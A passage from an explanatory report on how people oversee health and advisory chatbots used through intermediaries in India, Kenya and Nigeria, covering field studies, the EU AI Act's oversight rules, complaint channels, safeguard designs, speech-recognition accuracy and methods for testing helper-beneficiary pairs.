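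*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether health workers in Nigeria could tell good advice from bad. In two clinics in the city of Kano, 21 health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and could then revise it. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment.

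The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. Of all its recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the workers followed. The workers were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. They reported a mistake by the model for 0.5% of patients, although more than half agreed in a final survey that it made mistakes. They may have reported so few because each report required a written explanation. In one case, the model recommended making sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

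These workers had far more training than ASHAs, but no patient was going to receive the treatment they wrote down, so they might have been less careful than they would be with a real patient. The physician's plan used as the standard could also have been wrong.

The study gives the best evidence of how much an overseer misses by not meeting the patient. In a selected group of 59 cases, senior doctors who read only the notes judged that the model's help had cut the share of plans with errors by about 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients put the drop at about four points, which could have been due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the senior doctors may have known more about long-term risks, or that the examining physicians knew more about what would work for these patients.

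In Kenya, the physicians who found 13–16% fewer errors at Penda were reading notes, and the later trial found better notes but no clear change in patients' health. A deployer that evaluates its chatbot only from logs could likewise see an improvement that beneficiaries never notice.

### What the EU requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. It doesn't govern a chatbot used only in Rajasthan or Nairobi, but it is a useful benchmark. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware that people tend to rely on machines too much, and override or stop it. An organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

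| Requirement | ASHABot trial | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | About 15 minutes of training, including a reminder about mistakes | Training, coaching and discussion of real cases |
| Avoid relying on it too much | Health workers checked less over time | Clinicians often rejected advice, but also kept harmful advice in their notes |
| Have the authority to override it | Health workers could ignore any answer | Clinicians made every final decision |
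| Have enough support | Nurse-midwives had no pay or time set aside for the work | Penda tracked alerts and coached clinicians |

The law would cover few of these helpers. Its duties don't apply to someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a nephew who uses it to look up his aunt's tablets has no legal duty to oversee it. A general chatbot that answers his question may not count as high-risk either. AI Consult probably would count as high-risk in Europe, because it is medical software that influences treatment. Kenya's medical-device regulator decided that the tool was outside its scope.

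The EU AI Act aims to protect everyone's health, safety and rights, not only the user's. But it does not require the overseer to have met the person affected or to know what that person has been told. A well-trained nurse could satisfy the rules and still approve ibuprofen for a woman she doesn't know is pregnant. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

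### Testing whether overseers catch mistakes

A reviewer can test operators with invented patients and a version of the chatbot that gives some wrong answers on purpose. Out of 40 answers, 10 might be wrong, including a few that are wrong only because of something the operator can see, such as a pregnancy. The reviewer should count both the wrong answers and the correct answers that the operator rejects. An operator who rejects three of the 10 wrong answers and nine of the 30 correct ones has rejected 30% of each, so she is not telling them apart. The reviewer should explain the test afterwards, correct every wrong answer, and repeat the test with new cases after two months, since the ASHAs' checking declined with experience.

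The reviewer can test expert review by sending questions with known answers at the hours when helpers ask them. In Rajasthan, health workers sent 37% of their messages between 5 and 9 a.m., and nurse-midwives sent no replies after 5 p.m. The most useful figure is the share of correct answers that arrive before the helper leaves the beneficiary. Some questions should omit an essential fact to test whether the expert can ask for it.

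The reviewer can compare what staff conclude from a conversation log with what the beneficiary says happened. If staff mark an answer as safe but the beneficiary reports hearing something different, reading more logs won't solve the problem.

### How a beneficiary could report harm

A woman who gets bad chatbot advice through a health worker may blame the health worker, her illness or herself, especially if she doesn't know the advice came from a chatbot. The two women in Rajasthan saw ASHABot's answer, so they at least knew it existed. They might not have known if the health worker had only repeated it to them.

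Patients in the randomised trial at Penda never saw the AI tool's screen, but the consent process told them that clinicians might use AI. In the earlier comparison, an ethics committee decided that the clinics' general consent form was enough, so some patients may not have known about the AI. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to the authorities if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken it, whether or not they used the system. This right is of little use to a person who doesn't know that AI was involved.

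A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system is safe. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's advice harms 40 of 1,000 beneficiaries. Half of the 40 connect the harm with the advice, a fifth of those know where to complain, and half of those complain. The deployer would receive two complaints on average, and about 13% of the time it would receive none.

Asking people what happened works better than waiting for them to complain. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit and asks whether they feel better, which they can answer without knowing anything about AI. Any Penda staff member can also file a safety report, which the clinical quality team reviews. During the 2025 comparison, the team checked whether the AI tool had caused the harm, failed to prevent it, or given a correct warning that the clinician missed. The team found no case in which the tool's advice had actively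 caused harm.

The calls reached only about 39% of patients. If the deployer in the example phoned all 1,000 beneficiaries with the same success, it would speak to about 15 of the 40 people harmed, provided they were as likely to answer as everyone else. Calls also miss people without a phone, and the randomised trial excluded patients whom the researchers could not contact afterwards. A deployer needs to visit some of the beneficiaries who depend on other people's phones, because the helper may answer the number in its logs, as with GiveDirectly's chatbot.

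A reviewer can test the complaints process by asking someone to play a beneficiary who has received a wrong answer in a test session. The actor knows only the helper's name, the date and what the helper told her, and she may not use the helper's phone. The test succeeds if she can reach someone independent of the helper who can find the conversation and work out whether the chatbot or the helper made the mistake. A complaint such as "She told me to stop my tablets and I got worse" should be enough for staff to start a search, even if she doesn't mention AI.

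## Changing the safeguards and testing the changes

A deployer that finds a safeguard failing can change what the system asks, what it shows or plays, what it stores, or what it relies on the helper to do. No published study seems to have tested all six changes below with helpers and language models, so most of the table is inferred from how people use phones and how chatbots work.

| Change | Gain | Cost | How it can fail |
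|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whom the answer is for | The chatbot can ask about the beneficiary's age, pregnancy or medicines | More data about someone who may not have agreed | The helper guesses, or says "me" to save time |
| Write one part for the helper and one for the beneficiary | She gets cautions in the system's own words | Longer answers, with more to translate and check | The helper skips her part, or other people overhear it |
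| Ask the beneficiary for spoken consent | The record shows her own choice | Extra time, and possibly a recording of her voice | She says yes because the helper is listening |
| Give her a record or a contact number | She can check the answer or complain without the helper | Staff to answer calls and find conversations | Someone who inspects her phone finds it |
| Train helpers and give them duties | Better questions and fewer omissions | Pay, supervision and time | Helpers treat the duty as a box to tick, or stop helping |
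| Offer a private mode without history | The next person to use the phone sees less | No evidence for a complaint or an audit | Notifications or other apps keep a trace |

### Asking whom the answer is for

The simplest version is a single question, "Is this for you or for someone else?" If the helper chooses "someone else", the chatbot can ask for the facts it needs. In the ibuprofen example, asking "Could she be pregnant?" would prevent the mistake, and the health worker could answer at a glance.

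Every extra question also collects data about the beneficiary. Suppose a user asks about a woman's back pain, and the chatbot asks its standard questions about age, village and pregnancy. A village of 1,000 people might have 15 pregnant women, only one of whom is 34. Anyone who knows the village could identify her from the log, even though nobody typed her name. Without those questions, the log would contain only an anonymous question about back pain.

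A deployer should therefore ask only for facts that could change the answer. It should ask about pregnancy when the question is about a painkiller, for example, and about the person's village when the question is about a local pension scheme. An age range is often enough, and the system can discard the details once it has answered. Short questions also make honest replies more likely. If saying "for me" gets a faster answer, a health worker with eight more homes to visit will soon notice and may say it even when she is asking for someone else.

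### Splitting the answer in two

If the woman with back pain isn't pregnant, the part for the helper could begin, "Check that she has no stomach ulcer or kidney disease and takes no blood thinners. If you aren't sure, ask a nurse first." The part for the woman could end, "Stop taking the tablets and go to the clinic if your stools turn black." The helper needs the first part while holding the phone, and the woman needs the second after the helper has gone.

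If the phone plays the part meant for the woman aloud, the helper only has to press a button instead of remembering the caution and rephrasing it. In the invented warning figures, doubling the share of helpers who passed a caution on also doubled the share of beneficiaries who were warned. Playing the caution aloud is probably the best first change, because it collects no new data and works whether the helper is a nephew or a health worker.

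Playing the answer aloud works badly when the subject is private. If a woman asks about contraception and the chatbot answers over a loudspeaker in a one-room house, the whole family hears. The chatbot should ask whether she can listen in private before it plays anything, and an earphone may be a better safeguard than any change in wording. Information she needs for her own decision, such as a cheaper treatment, also shouldn't be put in the helper's part of the answer, because she may never hear it.

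### Asking the beneficiary to speak for herself

Using a beneficiary's data and letting the helper act for her are separate decisions, so each needs its own question. For example, the phone could ask in her language, "May the clinic keep this question for three months so that a nurse can check the answer? You will get the answer either way." The system should treat silence or an unclear reply as a no, then repeat the recorded choice aloud so that she can correct it.

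A recording of her reply is better evidence than a tap, but people who know her could recognise her voice. The deployer could keep only the reply, the language and the time for a question about diet, but the recording may be worth the risk for a loan in her name.

Software that recognises only a few words may suit these questions. In *Towards Model as a Library*, Fendji (2026) proposes voice forms that work offline on a phone. Local speakers record each accepted word, typically five to ten times, and the software either matches a reply to one of those words or rejects it. It can't invent an answer, though it could still mistake "no" for "yes". Fendji has not yet built a working system or measured its accuracy.

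Even perfect speech recognition can't tell whether she spoke freely or said yes because the health worker was listening.

### Giving her a record without exposing her

A record lets the beneficiary check what the chatbot answered and complain if it was wrong. Some users also value being able to call a person. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) surveyed 36 farmers in Ghana about a system in which an agricultural officer checks the AI's draft advice. The farmers strongly agreed that knowing an officer had checked the advice increased their trust, and said a button to call that officer increased it further. These opinions about trust don't show whether the farmers got better advice or would have called to complain.

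Advice about crops is also rarely secret, but a text message such as "Your question about emergency contraception, 4 May" could put a woman in danger if her husband reads her messages. Shortening it to "Health line, code 318" removes the subject but still shows that she contacted a health service. Asking for her number so that the system can send the message creates another record.

One alternative is for the clinic to give everyone it sees a paper card with a contact number and a code, so that nobody can tell from the card what someone asked. She could also decline the card and give staff the date and the helper's name instead. When the helper is out of earshot, staff should ask her which she prefers.

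A private mode has the opposite strengths. It protects her from the next person who uses the phone, but the evidence is lost, and it doesn't hide the question from the helper, who typed it. If people have to switch the mode on, they may forget to, or they may not know what it does, like most of the South Asian women Bursztein and colleagues describe. A better default is to leave conversations for someone else out of the phone's history, whether or not the deployer keeps a copy for auditors.

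### Training helpers and giving them duties

Four duties would cover most of what a helper can do to protect a beneficiary. He tells her that the answer comes from an AI system, plays or reads the part of the answer meant for her in full, lets her answer the consent questions, and asks her to repeat the main instruction in her own words. A deployer can require a health worker it pays to carry out these duties and can check that they are done, but it can't require this of a nephew, so the screen has to show him the same instructions when he needs them.

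The decline in checking among ASHABot's users and the effect of coaching at Penda both suggest that training has to continue after the first day. Sehgal and colleagues also consider letting ASHAs practise conversations with a role-playing chatbot. Because ASHAs may defer to AI output, a practice chatbot that gave bad feedback could teach bad habits. ASHAs are also tired of digital reporting, and another app could add to their fatigue.

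Duties work poorly when the helper gains from breaking them. A shopkeeper who earns a commission on tablets may read every caution aloud as if the customer could ignore it. The deployer would do more good by removing the commission or having the customer buy elsewhere.

### A pharmacy app for a helper and a client

*Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (Orii, Cheruiyot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for both people from the start. The tablet app, Mara Divas, is for young women in Kisumu county, where pharmacies are a common source of contraception. A reproductive-health expert wrote the content in advance, and the paper does not describe the app as using a language model, so applying its findings to chatbots is an inference.

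The plan for a visit has four steps.

1. A young woman approaches the pharmacist, who takes her to a private counselling room with a tablet and headphones.

2. She uses the app for 5 to 20 minutes. It covers seven methods, including their side effects and how easy they are to keep private. She can read, listen or watch short videos of health workers and of actors playing young women who have used contraception. The app works in DhoLuo, Kiswahili and English.

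3. She answers five questions about what matters to her, and the app suggests methods that fit.

4. She talks to the pharmacist, who answers her questions and provides the method she wants or refers her to a clinic.

The pharmacist therefore helps at the beginning and the end, but does not choose what the person being helped learns in between. Someone who would otherwise depend on the pharmacist for all her information can compare what the pharmacist tells her with a second source.

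The researchers tested the design in four day-long workshops in April and May 2024, three with a total of 33 young women aged 15 to 24 and one with 10 pharmacy staff. Participants mapped out a typical pharmacy visit, tried the app, and discussed how the pharmacist should be involved. The young women also attempted set tasks, such as finding a particular video, while a facilitator watched.

A role-play in the staff workshop showed why a client might want time without the pharmacist. The pharmacist asked the client, played by a researcher, whether her religion allowed contraception. The pharmacist then insisted that she bring her boyfriend next time and asked for his contact details, although she had said she didn't want him involved. The pharmacist also worried about HIV and about her leaving school, while the client said she was worried only about pregnancy. Staff rated their own confidence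 in advising young women at a median of 5 out of 5, but earlier research had found pharmacy counselling in the region patchy and sometimes inaccurate.

The young women described being scolded, or hearing a pharmacist repeat their request loudly enough for other customers to hear. Some rehearsed what to say so that they wouldn't cry. Others covered their faces or pretended to be buying for someone else. Pharmacy staff said that some clients sent a younger sibling or a motorcycle-taxi driver for emergency contraception. Designers should expect the same evasion when a chatbot asks "Is this for you or for someone else?", and the chatbot's advice should still be safe if the "friend" is the person typing.

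Participants liked the headphones because nobody else could hear what they were listening to. The researchers replaced "family planning" with "pregnancy prevention", since a 16-year-old isn't planning a family, and added photographs when the younger participants couldn't interpret the icons. The researchers rejected a popular request to put the app in the app store. Only two of the 12 participants in the younger group had access to a smartphone, and anyone who found the app on a shared phone could conclude that its user was sexually active.

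The pharmacist was also useful for more than operating the tablet. Many in the younger group needed help to open the app or change the volume, and afterwards had questions that the app didn't answer. All 21 participants in the older groups owned a phone and used the tablet easily, but they still wanted a pharmacist to discuss particular methods with them and, in one woman's words, "affirm your choice".

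The workshops show that the design is promising, but not that it works in a busy pharmacy. Participants had to be comfortable reading, so the researchers learned little about women who can't read. Research staff, not pharmacists, helped the women use the tablets. The study did not measure how well the women understood each method or whether they got the one they wanted. About 100 young women used the app in a later feasibility study, and the researchers plan a randomised trial. The arrangement still depends on the pharmacist, who decides whether to offer the tablet and may profit from what the client buys.

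A more ambitious design would bring everyone into the same AI system. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes a fictional 16-year-old boy with kidney disease whose parent asks a chatbot for low-salt meal plans. The plans don't suit the family's eating habits or budget, and the doctor never sees them. In the proposed system, the AI would prepare a summary for the boy, his parent and the doctor, showing where their priorities differ. This could reveal a misunderstanding that would go unnoticed in a private chat, but it could also let the parent know whenever the boy eats crisps with his friends. Nobody has tested the system.

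### Whether speech will make helpers unnecessary

If a woman can ask a question aloud in her own language and hear the answer, she may not need anyone to read or type for her. This would remove many of the problems with consent and warnings, because the user and the beneficiary would be the same person. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) cites survey figures showing that more than half of women in the poorest fifth of Indian households can't read at all. A voice service can also work on a basic phone, which is why some services described in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) offer a phone line alongside WhatsApp or an app.

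Early signs suggest that this can work. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) reports that farmers of all literacy levels could use its WhatsApp chatbot, which explains readings from sensors in their fields. FormBharo, a voice agent, goes further and takes over a helper's task. It calls Hindi-speaking mothers or answers their calls, and fills in the form that enrols them in a maternal health programme. Health workers now do this one woman at a time. Dalmia and colleagues are piloting FormBharo in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, an Indian charity.

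Their published results come from 960 simulated calls, not from the pilot. The researchers assembled the calls from scripted answers that five women recorded in quiet and noisy conditions. With perfect transcripts, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model they chose to extract the answers, got every field right. When the researchers' chosen speech software transcribed the recordings, the model got 92.5% of fields right. The fields include phone numbers and a child's date of birth, and a mistake could delay a mother's enrolment. Real callers who hesitate or correct themselves would probably cause more errors.

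Speech recognition results for African languages vary widely. Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested unscripted speech, such as interviews and podcasts.

| Language | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | 16.5% |
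| Swahili | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Amharic | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| Yoruba | 27.1% | 29.6% |
| Hausa | 28.5% | 26.9% |
| Fula | 35.2% | 72.9% |
| Average of 14 languages | 23.8% | 32.1% |

The researchers work for Intron Health, the company that makes Sahara-v2, and the test lists only 46 sentences in Fula. But *WaxalNet* (2026) found a similar error rate for Fula, 38.7%, with a model adapted to the language. Error rates for its adapted models ranged from 11.2% in Luganda to 69.2% in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. Free models that a charity could run itself still lag in many languages. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 openly available models in 39 African languages, and the lowest median error rate was 32%.

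These rates can exaggerate the problem. In the FormBharo tests, one speech system's word error rate in Hindi fell from 83.5% to 6.2% once an AI model had discounted differences in spelling and wording that didn't change the meaning. But one wrong word can be dangerous if it is "not" or the number of tablets. Sahara-v2's average error rate was 20% in sentences containing numbers, compared with 16% in sentences about health. Those figures count every word in the sentence, so they don't show how often the number itself was wrong.

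Speech will probably replace much of the reading and typing in languages such as Swahili and Hindi, and later in others, but it won't replace everything helpers do. It can't give Shobana a phone while her husband is at work, or collect emergency contraception for a young woman who is afraid of the pharmacist. People who could manage alone may also want somebody they trust to confirm the advice, as the older Kenyan women and the Ghanaian farmers did.

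Others would prefer to avoid a helper. AP's *How AI health care chatbots learn from the questions* (2024) describes Komal Vilas Thatkare, a 32-year-old mother in Mumbai who had only men at home and nobody to ask about her most private health concerns. She used Myna Bolo, a sexual and reproductive health chatbot from the Myna Mahila Foundation, a local women's organisation, and a helper would have taken away the privacy she wanted from it.

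The same chatbot also has a version with helpers. Myna Mahila Foundation's *Organisational Profile* (2025) claims that combining it with health workers increased women's engagement by 20%, but gives no details of the measurement. MIT Solve's *AI Assisted Healthcare Workers with Myna Bolo (‘Speak’ in Hindi)*, which presents the project, argues that reliable and empathetic people are essential in urban slums where mistrust is widespread. More engagement could mean that health workers make the chatbot more useful, or that women find it hard to refuse someone in person.

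A large trial of Myna Bolo should answer part of the question. Jalota and Moshfegh (2026), in *AI-Supported Sexual and Reproductive Health Information and Care-Seeking among Women in India*, registered a plan to assign about 4,000 Mumbai women aged 18 to 45 at random to four equal groups:

1. No intervention.
2. About 30 health messages over three months.
3. The messages and a text chatbot on WhatsApp.
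4. The messages, the text chatbot and a voice agent that can also call the women.

The researchers planned to measure how much the women used the tools, what they learned, and whether they sought care, and to ask how private the tools felt. The trial was due to end on 30 September 2026, and the registry entry lists no results. Stanford Impact Labs' *Evidence for AI-Enabled Women's Health Care* calls it an open question whether such tools replace human care or lead women to seek it.

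The trial can't show whether speech makes helpers unnecessary. Every participant needs access to a phone with WhatsApp, which leaves out many of the women who depend on someone else. The fourth group gets unprompted calls as well as speech, so a better result there could come from either. No group is assigned a health worker, so the trial won't test the 20% claim. The Gates Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of an AI-Powered Chatbot for Heavy Menstrual Bleeding* describes another trial with 400 women, which will cover only one condition.

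For now, deployers should offer a speech option and keep the protections for people who use a helper. They should also count how many people stop using helpers once speech is available, and ask the others why they still use one.

### Why testing the model alone misleads

A deployer who tests these changes by sending the chatbot hundreds of written questions and marking its answers could greatly overestimate how well it will perform when people use it. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but in fewer than 34.5% when members of the public used them.

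The 1,298 participants worked on ten medical scenarios. According to the updated version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), those who used a model were worse at identifying conditions than those who used other sources, and no better at choosing the right care. They left out information the model needed and found its suggestions hard to use.

The gap of 60 percentage points arose with only one person between the facts and the model, and a helper adds a second.

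Medical training does not necessarily close the gap. The same paper describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which a language model performed well alone but did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Testing each part of a system separately can also be misleading. In the FormBharo tests, GPT-5.5 was the best model at extracting answers from perfect transcripts, but with real speech it completed 89.4% of the form correctly, and several other models did better.

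Deployers often try to save money by having a language model play the user in tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the AI agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with real people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to real people, who scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

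A deployer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of real Americans on tasks where it always failed with simulated users, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Among people aged 18 to 34, the average gap between simulated and real results was 13.0 percentage points for white Americans who spoke standard English and 18.9 for Indians. Changing only the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to nine points.

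Everyone in that study was proficient in English and acted for themselves. Simulating both a helper and a beneficiary would probably be harder still. If one model plays both, it has access to what the beneficiary is too embarrassed to mention, and no information is lost between them. Simulation is still an easy way to find crashes and obviously bad answers before taking up real people's time.

### Rewriting a test for two people

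Most deployers already have test questions that assume one user, and a reviewer can convert these instead of writing new ones. In one invented case, the beneficiary has bloody diarrhoea. She needs medical attention that day and should drink rehydration solution in the meantime.

| | Test with one user | Test with a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The tester types all of them | Only the beneficiary knows them |
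| Question | "I've had diarrhoea since yesterday and there is blood in it. What should I do?" | The beneficiary explains the problem in her own words, and the helper asks the chatbot |
| Consent | The tester taps "Allow" | The beneficiary decides whether the clinic may keep the question |
| Correct result | The answer recommends seeing a health worker today | The beneficiary knows to go today, made her own choice about her data, and can mix the solution |

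The reviewer then runs the test in five steps.

1. Recruit real pairs, such as a mother and the daughter who usually helps her, or a shopkeeper and a regular customer. Two strangers would not have the same habits or the same reasons for embarrassment.

2. Tell the beneficiary the facts in private, aloud if she can't read. Include one that she might prefer not to mention, such as the blood.

3. Let the pair use the chatbot as they normally would, without prompting them.

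4. Speak to the beneficiary alone and score three things. She understood if she can explain what to do today and why. She agreed if the system's record of her choice matches her own account, and she knew she could refuse. To score what she did, give her a packet of rehydration salts meant for one litre, some clean water and containers of several sizes, and see whether she mixes it correctly. She shouldn't drink it.

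5. Give the same facts to the model directly, and to other people who use the chatbot for themselves. If the model succeeds and both groups of people fail, the helper is not the main problem.

The pair passes only if the beneficiary passes on all three scores. The reviewer should explain afterwards that the illness was invented and correct any wrong advice.

This procedure will miss the worst helpers. A man who controls his wife's phone is unlikely to volunteer, or to behave normally if he does. Reviewers should test that situation with actors, repeating the five-minute phone search from the chat history test. Any trace of the private question counts as a failure.

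### A worked test with 60 pairs

Suppose a deployer wants good evidence that more than 80% of pairs would pass. It recruits 60 pairs, each with a different helper, and sets the pass mark at 54 before the test begins. If the true rate were only 80%, the chatbot would reach 54 about 3% of the time. In a larger test with a pass mark that kept this chance at 3%, a chatbot whose true rate was modestly above 80% would be more likely to pass.

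| Pairs tested | Pass mark | Chance of passing if the true rate is 80% | If it is 90% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 3% | 61% | 97% |
| 120 | 104 | 4% | 91% | Over 99% |

The 80% is only an example, which might be reasonable for advice about compost but far too low for insulin doses. Testing 10 helpers with six beneficiaries each would also produce 60 sessions but give much weaker evidence, because one careless helper could cause six failures.

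Suppose that in a test of 60 pairs, 54 beneficiaries understood the advice, 55 made their own choice about their data, and 56 mixed the solution correctly. Each score reaches the required 54, so a reviewer who looked at them separately would approve the chatbot. But if the six, five and four failures all involved different people, only 45 pairs passed all three checks, and the chatbot clearly failed.

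The deployer can use the individual failures to decide what to change. If four of the six women who misunderstood never told the helper about the blood, the chatbot could ask about it directly and let the woman listen through an earphone and answer by pressing a key. If the five consent failures happened because helpers pressed "yes" without asking, the phone could play the question aloud. If four women mixed the whole packet into one glass, a picture of a one-litre bottle might help more than another sentence. The deployer should then test the new version with new pairs, since the first group has learned the right answer.

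A passing total can also hide a dangerous failure rate in one group of helpers. If all 30 relatives passed with their beneficiaries but only 24 of 30 shopkeepers did, the total would be exactly 54 and the chatbot would pass, even though one in five of the shopkeepers' customers was left without something they needed. The deployer should set a separate pass mark for each kind of helper it expects and recruit enough pairs of each kind to test it.

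To find out whether a change helped, the deployer has to randomly assign pairs to the old and new versions and compare the results. A test needs about 80 pairs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80%. A small charity that can't recruit that many could still test 20 pairs and fix what goes wrong, as long as it doesn't present 18 passes out of 20 as proof that the system is safe.

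Some failures should stop the test regardless of the total. If the system sends a message about contraception to a phone that the beneficiary said her husband reads, the deployer should turn that feature off the same day.
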